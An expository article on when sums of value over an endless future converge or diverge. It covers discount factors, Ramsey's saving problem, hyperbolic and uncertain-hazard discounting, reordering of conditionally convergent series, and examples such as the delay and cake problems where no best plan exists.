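# Convergent and divergent objectives over an unbounded future

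## Objectives that add up value over time

Many theories of choice score a course of action by adding up the value it brings at each moment. Economists use such totals to work out how much a nation should save, engineers use them to schedule repairs, and reinforcement learning programs are usually designed to maximize them. If the count stops at a fixed date, the total is finite and an agent can try to maximize it. Without an end date, the total may still be finite, but it may also grow without bound or oscillate forever, in which case trying to maximize it may not single out any plan.

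The horizon of an objective is how far into the future it counts value. An objective is convergent if the total value it counts approaches a finite number as the horizon grows, and divergent if that total grows without limit or never settles.

### Policies and reward streams

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward (negative for a penalty), and the surroundings move to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a retailer's stock software that checks inventory every midnight and calculates what to order. "Markov" in the title means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

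A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The retailer's policy might be to order fifty units when fewer than twenty remain. If nothing is uncertain, the agent can write down all its actions in advance, and the policy is a plan. A policy's score depends on its reward stream, the sequence of values r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on that it yields over time.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that delivers mail. The robot earns 10 at each step when no mail is waiting to be collected or delivered, and 0 otherwise. In one short episode, mail arrives after the first step, and the robot picks it up, carries it to the office and hands it over. The rewards are 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10.

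The running total after n steps is the sum of the first n rewards:

V_n = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(n−1)

For the robot's episode, V_6 is 20. The total over an unbounded future is the limit of V_n as n grows, if that limit exists. In continuous time, the reward arrives as a flow r(t). The running total is the integral of r(t) from 0 to T, and the total over all time is the limit of that integral as T grows. When chance is involved, V_n is the expected total, the average over possible histories weighted by their probabilities.

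Adding up value over time assumes that the pattern of a stream doesn't matter. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that a steady life and a life of sharp ups and downs count as equally good if their totals are the same. Some goals that look non-additive can be made to fit the model. For example, a robot with a nine o'clock deadline can't be rewarded correctly if its state omits the time. Boutilier and colleagues note that one can add the time to the state, though this makes the model larger and more unwieldy.

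### What a running total can do

The reward stream 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has running totals of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each new reward closes half of the remaining distance to 2, so the totals converge to 2 even though the rewards never stop.

The stream 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which grow without bound. The running total of the stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays bounded but never converges. It is 1 after an odd number of steps and 0 after an even number, so the plan's score depends on when the count stops.

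When two plans' total values both grow without limit, adding up value over all time can't rank them. Suppose mail keeps arriving, and a fast robot earns 10 every ten steps while a slow one earns 10 every hundred. After 10,000 steps the fast robot has 10,000 and the slow one 1,000. Over all time both totals are infinite, so the objective can't distinguish the robots, even though one earns reward ten times as fast. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, therefore treat an infinite limit as no limit at all, and allow no comparison between two infinite values or between an infinite value and a finite one. The robots can be compared by average reward per step (1 against 0.1) or by which running total eventually stays ahead, but these are different objectives with their own problems.

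The commonest remedy is to shrink later rewards. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies value once for each step of delay, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. The total becomes

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …

With γ = 0.9, the stream of ones has the discounted sum S = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … Everything after the first term is 0.9 times the whole series, so S = 1 + 0.9S, which gives S = 10. The running total is about 6.5 after ten steps and 9.95 after fifty. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the sum again grows without limit.

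| Reward stream | Running totals, γ = 1 | Limit, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 | 1.82 |
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, … | none: grows without limit | 10 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | none: never settles | 0.53 |

The two robots now get finite scores as well. If each earns its first 10 immediately, the brisk one scores about 15.4 and the sluggish one about 10.0. This ranks them correctly, but the scores no longer reflect the tenfold difference between them, because at γ = 0.9 a reward a hundred steps away adds almost nothing.

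In continuous time, the discount rate ρ replaces γ, and value at time t has weight e^(−ρt). The two give the same discount over one unit of time when γ = e^(−ρ), so a small ρ corresponds to a γ close to 1. With ρ = 0.1, a steady flow of 1 per unit of time has a discounted total of 1/0.1, which is again 10.

### Why drop the end date

The agent could avoid these problems by ignoring everything after a fixed date, but one reason not to is that nobody knows the right date. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes a gold-mining machine and two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. Each time the machine digs, it either brings up a fixed fraction of the gold left in that mine or breaks beyond repair. The owner wants to maximise the gold mined before the machine breaks, so any fixed number of digs would be the wrong horizon.

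Discounting can also describe an agent with an unknown lifetime. Suppose that after every step the agent continues with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1 − γ. It collects the reward at step t only if it survives t such draws, which has probability γ^t, so its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. At γ = 0.9 the agent lasts ten steps on average, which also explains why a stream of ones adds up to 10. Frederick and colleagues distinguish this kind of discounting, where the future counts for less because it may not arrive, from "time preference", which is wanting the same satisfaction sooner rather than later. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ misdescribes cases in which the risk of stopping depends on the state or the agent's actions. Bellman's machine is such a case whenever one mine is more dangerous than the other.

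Some tasks need no discounting even though their length is not known in advance. If the agent is sure to reach a goal eventually, and nothing accrues afterwards, its total value can stay finite. Boutilier and colleagues call these tasks indefinite-horizon problems.

The other main reason is that no date seems like the right one to stop caring about what happens. Choosing an end date also means someone has to assign a value to everything after it. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed a community that "goes on for ever". He also considered a person with a fixed lifespan. If the life is long enough, the person may save at first and then run the savings down, which Ramsey called "splashing". How far the savings fall depends on how much the person means to leave to heirs, which has to be decided outside the calculation.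 Puterman and Chan's finite models similarly need a terminal reward for the state in which the process ends, but their infinite models do not.

An endless problem can also be more convenient than a finite one. In a finite problem, the best action with a hundred steps to go may differ from the best action with three to go, so each number of remaining steps needs a separate calculation. An endless problem with unchanging rules looks the same from step 1,000 as from step 0, so a single function of the state replaces a whole sequence of functions. This is one reason Bellman recommended what he called the "fictitious infinite process".

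### Origins

The literature began in both economics and the mathematics of planning. Ramsey refused to discount in his main argument, calling the practice "ethically indefensible", and so could not rely on a finite sum of enjoyment. Instead, he minimised the total, over all time, of the gap between actual enjoyment and the best obtainable rate, which he named Bliss. That total can be finite if the nation approaches Bliss fast enough. Later in the same paper he tried a constant discount rate that halves the weight of value every century, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Paul Samuelson wrote down the exponentially discounted integral in 1937, but over a finite period and, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, only as a step towards measuring utility. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral.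 Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest, according to Frederick and colleagues. In mathematics, Richard Bellman built dynamic programming on the principle of optimality, under which, whatever the first decision, the remaining ones must be the best possible from the state it leads to. His *A Markovian decision process* (1957) examined long-run behaviour in an equipment-replacement problem. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, then studied a system with finitely many states and actions, found the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult", and approached it by letting the discount factor rise towards 1.

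### Three questions to ask of an objective

An objective over an unbounded future can be tested in three ways: whether each plan has a definite value, whether a best plan exists, and whether the answer still holds after small changes to the problem and repeated search for something better. An objective can pass one of these tests and fail the next, though people often treat them as a single problem of "infinity".

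The streams above have definite values. The plan that yields 1, −1, 1, −1, … has no definite value without discounting, and the two robots have no definite values that help in choosing between them.

There may be no best plan even when every plan has a definite, finite value. Suppose an agent can collect a single prize, worth 1 − 1/n if it waits n steps, and does not discount. Waiting ten steps brings 0.9 and waiting a thousand brings 0.999. The value stays below 1 but always increases with waiting, so no collection date is best. Bellman warned in 1954 that, for an infinite process, one has to show that some policy attains the maximum. Until this is shown, he wrote "Sup", the smallest number that no plan's value exceeds, instead of "Max". With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best plan is to collect the prize at step 4, for a discounted value of about 0.49.

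A problem is well-posed if every plan has a definite value, a best plan exists, and small changes to the problem change the answer only a little. The last condition matters because nobody knows rewards or discount factors exactly. Suppose a plan never earns anything, but somebody overestimates its reward by 0.001 per step. The error raises the plan's total from 0 to 0.01 if γ = 0.9, but from 0 to infinity if γ = 1. The change in the answer should be measured in value, because a small change to the problem can change which plan is best. Offered 1 now or 3 in ten steps, an agent with γ = 0.89 should take the 1 and an agent with γ = 0.90 should wait. This difference is harmless because the second agent would lose less than 0.05 in discounted value by taking the 1.

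Optimisation pressure is how hard, and how many times, a search pushes towards a higher score on the objective. In the prize problem, more pressure leads to a later collection date. Each round of search improves the score, from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, but an agent that postpones collecting as long as a better date remains will never collect, and gets 0. Bellman's method of improving a policy round by round guarantees that the score never falls, but not that the search arrives at a best plan.

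Stronger optimization is also more likely to find errors in estimated rewards. A search through a handful of plans may never encounter a worthless plan whose reward is overestimated by 0.001 per step, but a search through millions very likely will. If the search does not discount future rewards and ranks infinity above every finite number, it will choose that plan over one that yields a total reward of one million and then stops, because the error adds up to infinity over an unbounded future.

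## When a total over an endless future is finite

An error of 0.001 per step adds up to infinity only if it recurs forever at full weight. The total stays finite if the process ends, or if either the weight given to later steps or the rewards themselves shrink fast enough.

### How fast is fast enough

A running total cannot converge unless its terms approach zero, because otherwise it keeps changing by at least some fixed amount. But terms can approach zero and still add up to infinity, as in the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … Its third and fourth terms together come to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total eventually passes any number. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so someone watching the total could easily conclude that it had settled.

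The sum of the terms 1/t², which begins 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, converges to about 1.64. In general, the terms 1/t^β have a finite sum if β is greater than 1 and an infinite one otherwise. Geometric terms shrink faster still. If every term is positive and at most a fixed fraction q of the one before, with q below 1, the total can't exceed the first term divided by 1 − q. Many other streams can be shown to converge by comparison, because a stream converges if its terms are never larger in size than the corresponding terms of a convergent series of positive numbers.

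Discount weights are summable if their sum over all future steps, W, is finite. If no reward is larger than M in size, then by the comparison test the discounted total converges and lies between −MW and MW, whatever the agent does. For example, the weights γ^t with γ = 0.99 sum to 100 over t = 0, 1, 2, …, so if rewards are at most 1, no policy can score more than 100.

If the weights are not summable, the total can still converge, but only in suitable environments. For this case, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, require the expected remaining value to shrink to zero over time. This even allows an agent not to discount at all, an approach they find elegant because the environment itself can make early rewards larger or delay risky, in more complicated ways than any list of weights can. Explicit weights let whoever controls the agent adjust how shortsighted it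 is. Because a designer can choose the weights but usually not the environment, explicit weights are also safer when nobody knows how the rewards will behave.

### Growth against discounting

Summable weights guarantee a finite total only if the rewards are bounded. Suppose instead that a flow starts at 1 and grows at rate g, while the agent discounts at rate ρ. Its discounted value at time t is e^(gt) × e^(−ρt), or e^(−(ρ−g)t), and the total over all time is

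∫ e^(−(ρ−g)t) dt = 1/(ρ − g), if ρ is greater than g.

With 2% growth, the total is 100 at a discount rate of 3% and 1,000 at 2.1%. At exactly 2%, growth cancels discounting, so every year adds the same amount and the total is infinite.

Close to that boundary, the total is finite but not very useful. At ρ = 2.1%, half of it arrives after the first 693 years, compared with 69 years at 3%. The total is also very sensitive to the growth forecast. If growth is 1.9% instead of 2%, the total falls from 1,000 to 500, and if growth is 2.1%, the total is infinite. A forecaster therefore needs to distinguish between these rates to know whether the objective converges.

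Sustained exponential growth in a flow can make its discounted total infinite, but slower growth cannot. A flow that starts at zero and rises by 1 every year has a discounted total of 1/ρ², or about 1,111 at a discount rate ρ of 3%. The total is also finite for a flow that grows as any fixed power of t, because exponential discounting eventually shrinks it faster than it grows.

The same comparison of rates determines when to make a single decision. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that an agent with one prize to collect should wait while the prize grows faster than the discount rate, and collect when the two rates become equal. Tannira and Bettencourt find this rule in problems from economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. The decision depends on the difference between the rates, so slower growth has the same effect as heavier discounting.

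Growth in consumption is not the same as growth in value, because a second meal usually matters less than the first. Economists often represent this with the utility function

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where c is consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An additional unit is worth c^(−η), so at η = 2 doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit to a quarter.

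If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, then c = e^(gt), and

u = e^((1−η)gt)/(1 − η)

Utility therefore grows at rate (1 − η)g instead of g. Discounting multiplies it by e^(−ρt), so the integral converges if ρ exceeds (1 − η)g. At η = 1 the utility formula would divide by zero, so economists use ln c instead. This rises by g every year, and its discounted integral converges for any positive ρ.

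| η | Utility of consumption c | Utility flow at 2% growth | The total converges if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | grows at 2% | ρ > 2% |
| 0.5 | 2√c | grows at 1% | ρ > 1% |
| 1 | ln c | rises by 0.02 a year | ρ > 0 |
| 2 | −1/c | shrinks towards 0 at 2% | ρ = 0 is enough |

An agent that can invest has some control over its own growth rate. At a constant return r, it can keep its consumption growing at any rate below r by consuming little enough at the start. If η is less than 1, the best achievable total is therefore finite only if ρ exceeds (1 − η)r, not just (1 − η) times today's growth rate. At a 5% return and η = 0.5, a discount rate of 2% keeps the total finite for an economy that grows at 3%, but not for one that is free to save more and grow faster.

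### The shortfall from Bliss

At η = 2, the total converges without discounting. Utility is −1/c, which is negative but approaches zero as consumption grows. With 2% growth from c = 1, total utility over all time is −1/0.02, or −50.

This result depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Replacing −1/c with 1 − 1/c would not change any comparison over a fixed period, since every plan would gain the same amount. But the flow of utility would then approach 1, and its total would be infinite. The total converges under −1/c because utility approaches the scale's zero, so the total of −50 is the accumulated shortfall from that level.

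Ramsey used a more general form of this device when he minimised the shortfall from Bliss. A community might reach Bliss because more capital would bring no more income or leisure, or because people could not enjoy any more than they already do, or it might only approach it. He dismissed the remaining possibility, that enjoyment rises without limit, because he argued that economic causes alone could never produce more than a finite rate of enjoyment. His method needs that assumption, since utility with η = 0.5 or η = 1 has no ceiling from which to measure a shortfall.

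Minimising the total shortfall from Bliss gives a rule for saving, and John Maynard Keynes suggested a short argument for it. Suppose a community saves z pounds a year. If it saves one pound less this year, it reaches every later stage 1/z of a year late. The delay increases the total shortfall by 1/z times the current shortfall, but the community gains the enjoyment from spending one more pound. At the best rate of saving, the loss equals the gain, so z times the enjoyment from the extra pound equals the current shortfall.

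Ramsey illustrated this with a family that has £500 a year. He calculated that it should save about £300 and spend £200. Spending £200 gives 3 units of enjoyment, while Bliss gives 8, so the shortfall is 5. An extra pound spent is worth about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 is also 5. He acknowledged that £300 was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

Approaching Bliss is necessary but not sufficient for a finite total shortfall. Suppose utility is −1/c and consumption rises by a fixed amount each year, from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on. The yearly shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, the harmonic series, so the total shortfall is infinite even though the community gets arbitrarily close to Bliss. Ramsey passed over this when he called reaching Bliss, or approaching it indefinitely, "infinitely more desirable than any other course of action". His statement holds for plans that approach Bliss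 quickly enough, such as any plan with steady percentage growth in consumption when η = 2.

### How far discount weights reach

Two sets of summable weights can give very different importance to the distant future. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compares them by their effective horizon, the number of steps that account for half of the remaining discount weight. He numbers steps from 1 and attaches each weight to a date rather than a delay. Tying weights to dates keeps the agent's plans consistent over time.

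| Discount | Weight at step k | Weight remaining from step k | Effective horizon at step k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^k/(1 − γ) | ln 2/ln(1/γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k |
| Power | 1/k^(1+ε), with ε > 0 | about 1/(εk^ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² |

Under geometric discounting, an agent's effective horizon stays the same as it ages. The horizon is about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. Whatever γ a designer picks, some tasks need a longer horizon. Hutter notes that looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

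Under quadratic discounting, the horizon equals the agent's age. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies within the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, within the next 1,000. Other power discounts also give a horizon proportional to age, with a multiple of 3 when ε = 0.5 and 1,023 when ε = 0.1. This appeals to Hutter because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. He suggests that people behave somewhat like this, since someone aged k years rarely plans more than k years ahead.

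The sum of the near-harmonic weights only just converges. Starting from step 2, it is about 2.11. After a million steps, about 0.07 of this is still to be added, and reducing the remainder to 0.01 takes around 10^43 steps. A computer program that added up rewards until the total stopped changing would get the wrong answer.

Except for the geometric discount, every discount in the table that never reaches zero gives an infinite total when rewards grow exponentially, however slowly. If rewards grow by 2% per step, for example, the quadratically weighted terms shrink until about step 100 and then grow without limit. A designer who replaces geometric discounting with power discounting to make an agent more farsighted therefore loses some protection against growing rewards, and needs to know that the rewards are bounded or grow slowly enough for the total to stay finite.

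Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + κt), can produce an infinite total even when rewards are bounded. With κ = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so a constant reward of 1 has an infinite total. Other positive values of κ change how fast the total grows, but it is still infinite. This is awkward because hyperbolic weights are supposed to describe real behaviour. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence for them in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

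Lattimore and Hutter suggest changing the weight 1/(1 + κt) to 1/(1 + κt)^β, with β slightly above 1. With κ = 1 and β = 1.1, the modified weights add up to about 10.6. At a delay of 100 steps, the original weight is 0.0099 and the modified one is 0.0062, and the two are proportionally closer at shorter delays. Experiments with delays of days or months could hardly establish that a person's weights have a finite sum, because that depends entirely on delays far longer than anyone can test.

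### A constant risk of ending

As noted earlier, a constant probability γ of continuing after each step has the same effect as a discount factor of γ. In continuous time, suppose the risk of ending is λ per unit of time, called the hazard rate. Divide the period up to t into n short intervals. The chance of surviving each one is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − λt/n)^n

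which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows. This is the weight that a discount rate of λ would give. The expected lifetime is 1/λ.

The risk doesn't have to be constant for the total to converge. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which two players move through a series of states and collect payoffs. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recalls that he required play to end with probability 1. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* derive a bound for the case where each step ends the game with probability at least s and pays at most M in size. The chance of reaching step t is then at most (1 − s)^t, so the size of the expected total is at most

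M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

If the process has at least a 1% chance of ending at each step and each payoff is at most 5, the expected total is at most 500, even if the chance of ending varies with the state and the moves.

Even with a risk of ending, a process can still have an infinite expected total if its rewards grow fast enough. This happens, for example, if rewards grow by 2% a year and the risk of ending is 1% a year, although the process is certain to end eventually.

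### When the risk is unknown

Certainty of ending is not enough for bounded rewards either. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but the agent doesn't know it, and assigns it an exponential distribution with mean κ. Low rates are then the most likely, and higher ones become steadily less so. The chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over all possible rates:

s(t) = ∫ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ)/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt)

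This is the hyperbolic weight. Sozou published the derivation in a 1998 paper, and Fedus and colleagues use it to build learning programs that discount hyperbolically. They use only tasks with finite episodes, where the infinite total doesn't arise.

Suppose an agent survives to time t with probability 1/(1 + κt), where κ > 0. This probability falls to zero over an unbounded future, so the agent will certainly end. Its expected lifetime is the area under the survival curve, because each moment contributes the probability that the agent is still running. Up to time T that area is ln(1 + κT)/κ, which grows without limit as T increases. The expected lifetime is therefore infinite, and so is the expected total of a steady flow of 1 per unit time.

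Suppose the agent faces a mean risk of 0.1 per step. If it knew that the risk was exactly 0.1, it would expect to last 10 steps and would have almost no chance of lasting 1,000. If it knows only the mean, its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about 1%, because the risk may be much lower than 0.1. Survival is evidence that the risk is low, so by step 90 a surviving agent's estimated risk has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

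The expected lifetime is infinite only because the hazard rate could be close to zero. At a hazard rate of λ, the average lifetime is 1/λ, and the exponential distribution puts enough probability near λ = 0 to make the average of 1/λ infinite. Adding a minimum risk of one in a million per step to the unknown risk reduces the expected lifetime from infinity to about 109 steps. Whether the objective converges therefore depends on a risk too small for any agent to detect from experience.

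A different distribution can also restore convergence. Tannira and Bettencourt consider the Gamma family, whose shape parameter n controls how tightly the possible rates cluster around their mean. If the mean rate is m, the survival probability is

(1 + mt/n)^(−n)

The exponential distribution is the case n = 1, and as n grows the formula approaches ordinary exponential discounting. Integrating the formula gives an expected lifetime of n/((n − 1)m) if n is greater than 1, and infinity otherwise. With a mean risk of m = 0.1, the expected lifetime is 20 steps at n = 2 and 110 at n = 1.1. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) uses weights from this family for control problems that may stop at a random time, so whether its objective would converge over an endless run depends on the shape parameter n.

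Disagreement about discount rates has the same effect as uncertainty about risk. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a population in which everyone discounts exponentially but at different rates. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, the population's average weight is hyperbolic. A planner who averages people's weights then assigns an infinite value to a permanent steady flow, even though each person assigns it a finite value.

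Unpredictable interest rates can also make the weights shrink too slowly for the total to be finite. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) studies rates that follow a geometric random walk, in which the rate is multiplied or divided by a fixed factor each year with equal probability. The weight at time t is the value today of one unit received then, averaged over all possible paths of the rate. At long delays, paths on which the rate stays very low dominate this average, and their probability falls only as 1/√t. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2014) restates the result as a weight that approaches K/√t, where K is a constant, so any permanent positive flow has infinite value. These weights shrink even more slowly than hyperbolic ones.

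The result depends heavily on the random walk. Masoliver (2018) reports in *The value of the distant future* that, of the interest-rate models he and his co-workers examined, only the random walk failed to settle into exponential behaviour in the long run. In most of the others, the rate tends to return to an average. But an exponential with a negative rate grows, and interest rates after inflation are sometimes negative. When Farmer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to historical data from 14 countries, the long-run rate was positive for nine, including 2.1% for the United States, and negative for five. For Spain, the long-run rate was −6.4% even though the average rate was 5.7%, so a positive average interest rate does not guarantee summable weights. The negative estimates partly reflect periods of runaway inflation, so they are a poor guide to how anyone should value the future.

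### When the order of addition matters

A total can also converge because gains and losses cancel. The alternating harmonic series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

converges to ln 2, about 0.693. Its gains alone add up to infinity, and so do its losses. Mathematicians call this conditional convergence. A series converges absolutely if its total stays finite even when every loss counts as a gain of the same size.

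The order of addition makes no difference to an absolutely convergent total, but it can change a conditionally convergent one. To see how, halve every term of the series and insert zeros:

0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + …

This adds up to half of ln 2. Adding it to the original series, position by position, gives

1 + 0 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …

Without the zeros, this series has the same terms as the original, but with two gains before each loss. Its total is 1.5 ln 2, about 1.040.

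A reward stream has a natural order, so each of these streams has a definite undiscounted total. But an agent may be able to choose the order. Rescheduling here raises the agent's score by half, even though both plans contain the same gains and losses and every loss eventually arrives. This is a problem because an undiscounted objective is not supposed to depend on timing.

The total improves because the agent keeps postponing losses. The loss of 1/200 arrives at step 200 in the original order but at step 300 in the new one, and later losses are delayed even longer. After 300 steps in the new order, the agent has collected 200 gains but suffered only 100 losses. In the original order, 200 gains would have come with 100 more losses, which add up to about 0.35. The agent does suffer each of these later, but by then it has postponed others, so the amount outstanding stays near 0.35 forever,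 and this is the difference between the two totals.

Summable weights and bounded rewards rule this out, because the discounted total then converges absolutely. Postponing a loss still helps, but only because the loss carries less weight at its new date. Without discounting, the agent can keep improving its schedule by placing more gains before each loss. The total is about 1.39 with four gains before each loss and about 3.00 with a hundred. In general, p gains before each loss give a total of ln 2 + ½ ln p, which grows without limit as p increases, so no such schedule is best even though each has a finite total.

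## When there is no best plan

The agent that keeps postponing its losses has no best schedule because its score can rise without limit. There is also no best time to collect the prize that grows the longer an agent waits, even though no score can exceed 1.

### Waiting for a larger prize

Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar problem, in which an agent chooses at each step between moving right, which earns nothing, and moving up, which ends the game with a single reward. If it moves up at step t, the reward is

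(t + 1)/(t + 2)

In this delay problem, as with the earlier prize, stopping one step later always gives a larger reward, but an agent that never stops gets 0. Stopping immediately gives 1/2, and stopping at step 98 gives 0.99.

In the mail robot example, by contrast, both robots' totals are infinite, but the faster robot is clearly better because its running total eventually stays ahead. A rule for comparing infinite totals would rank the robots, but it wouldn't help with the delay problem, where every plan already has a finite value.

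Hutter considers the earlier prize, worth 1 − 1/k at step k, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The best plan is to wait until the last step. As the lifetime grows without bound, so does the best stopping step, and the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". He blames the undiscounted total, which counts a reward the same whether it arrives early or late. He thinks this may be acceptable over a finite lifetime but can be catastrophic over an infinite one.

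Discounting gives the delay problem a best plan. Stopping at step t is then worth γ^t(t + 1)/(t + 2). Waiting one more step multiplies the reward by (t + 2)²/((t + 1)(t + 3)), which is slightly more than 1, and multiplies its weight by γ, which is slightly less. Waiting therefore pays only as long as

t + 2 < 1/√(1 − γ)

and the agent should stop at the first step where this no longer holds.

| γ | 1/√(1 − γ) | Best stopping step | Reward collected | Discounted value |
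|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 8 or 9 (a tie) | 0.90 or 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 98 or 99 (a tie) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The best delay is finite for every γ below 1, but it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Dividing 1 − γ by 100 makes it roughly ten times as long. The value of the best plan approaches 1, while the plans themselves approach never stopping, which is worth 0. Hutter warns that the limit policy can perform very poorly whether the limit is taken in γ or in m, so a designer may have to fix some γ below 1 in advance, and he leaves open how to choose it. In the delay problem the choice doesn't matter much, since even with γ = 0.99 the agent collects 90% of the upper limit on its reward.

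### Making a cake last

In the second example, the agent has a cake of size 1 that never goes stale. Eating a slice of size c gives it a value of √c, and it does not discount. Small slices give more value for their size, so it helps to spread the cake out. Eating it all at once gives 1, and eating a quarter on each of four days gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. In general, N equal slices give

N × √(1/N) = √N

so 100 slices give 10 and 10,000 slices give 100.

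Some plans have an infinite total. If the slice on day t is proportional to 1/t², the slices add up to a finite cake, but their values are proportional to 1/t, so the total grows without limit, as the harmonic series does. This plan can easily be improved, even though no total exceeds infinity. Its first two slices are about 0.61 and 0.15, with a combined value of about 1.17. Two slices of 0.38 would use the same amount of cake and give about 1.23. The later slices stay the same, so the new plan's running total is ahead by about 0.06 from the second day onwards.

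The same trick improves any plan with two unequal slices, because evening them out raises the sum of their square roots. That leaves only plans with the same slice every day. The cake would run out if that slice were larger than zero, so the only such plan is to eat nothing, which is worse than every other plan. The cake problem therefore has no best plan, even if we rank plans by which running total eventually stays ahead.

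With a discount factor γ there is a best plan. It makes an extra crumb equally valuable on every day, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving a crumb from one day to another. On day t, counting from 0, an extra crumb is worth γ^t/(2√c) per unit of cake, so √c has to shrink in proportion to γ^t. Since the slices must add up to 1, the slice on day t is

(1 − γ²)γ^(2t)

and the whole plan is worth 1/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, the agent eats 19% of the remaining cake each day, for a total of 2.29. At γ = 0.99, it eats about 2% a day, for a total of 7.09. As γ approaches 1, the total grows without limit and every slice shrinks to nothing.

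Linear cake problems, where twice as much cake is worth twice as much, can go wrong in a similar way. *A Deterministic and Linear Model of Dynamic Optimization* (2025) scores a plan by a weighted sum of the cake left at each date. If all the weights are negative, the best plan is to eat everything at once. If they are all positive, the plan that never eats scores highest, although it gives the agent no satisfaction. Such a score has a maximum only because it counts uneaten cake as a success.

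The problem also arises in more realistic economic models. Gale showed in 1967 that an undiscounted growth model may have no best plan if it has several "golden rules", the steady states with the highest sustainable consumption. Later examples showed that having only one golden rule does not guarantee a best plan. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) recount these results in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* and construct an economy with two kinds of capital, one consumption good and a single golden rule, at which consumption stays at 2/9. With a small positive discount rate, the best plan from starting points near the golden rule is to circle it forever, with consumption alternately above and below 2/9. Without discounting, there is no best plan from any of these starting points.

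This failure has a different cause from the one in the cake problem. In the cake problem, every plan has a rival that eventually gets ahead of it and stays ahead. Some plans in the undiscounted economy avoid this, but each of them has a rival that repeatedly gets ahead and then falls behind again.

### What guarantees a best plan

A standard theorem guarantees a best plan if the set of plans is compact and value is continuous. Both conditions depend on how the distance between plans is defined. Lattimore and Hutter treat two plans as close if they behave identically for a long time. If the plans first differ at step T, the distance between them is e^(−T). Plans that stop at steps 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore successively closer to the plan that never stops.

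A set of policies is compact if every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to some policy in the set. This is always true if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. The agent then has only finitely many ways to behave at the first step, so infinitely many policies in the sequence must share one of them. Infinitely many of those must also agree at the second step, and so on. Together, these shared choices make up the policy that the subsequence converges to.

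If the agent has infinitely many actions, there may be no best plan even in a problem that lasts one step. Suppose it names a positive whole number n and immediately receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. A larger number always gives a larger reward, so no number is best. Discounting doesn't help, because there are no later rewards to discount.

Continuity means that policies that are close enough have nearly the same value. The delay problem violates this because, as the stopping step gets later, the policies approach never stopping and their values approach 1, but never stopping is worth 0. This is a discontinuity at infinity, where an endless series of improvements has a limit far worse than the policies approaching it. The cake problem has one too, because cutting the cake into more and more equal slices raises the total without limit while the plan approaches eating nothing.

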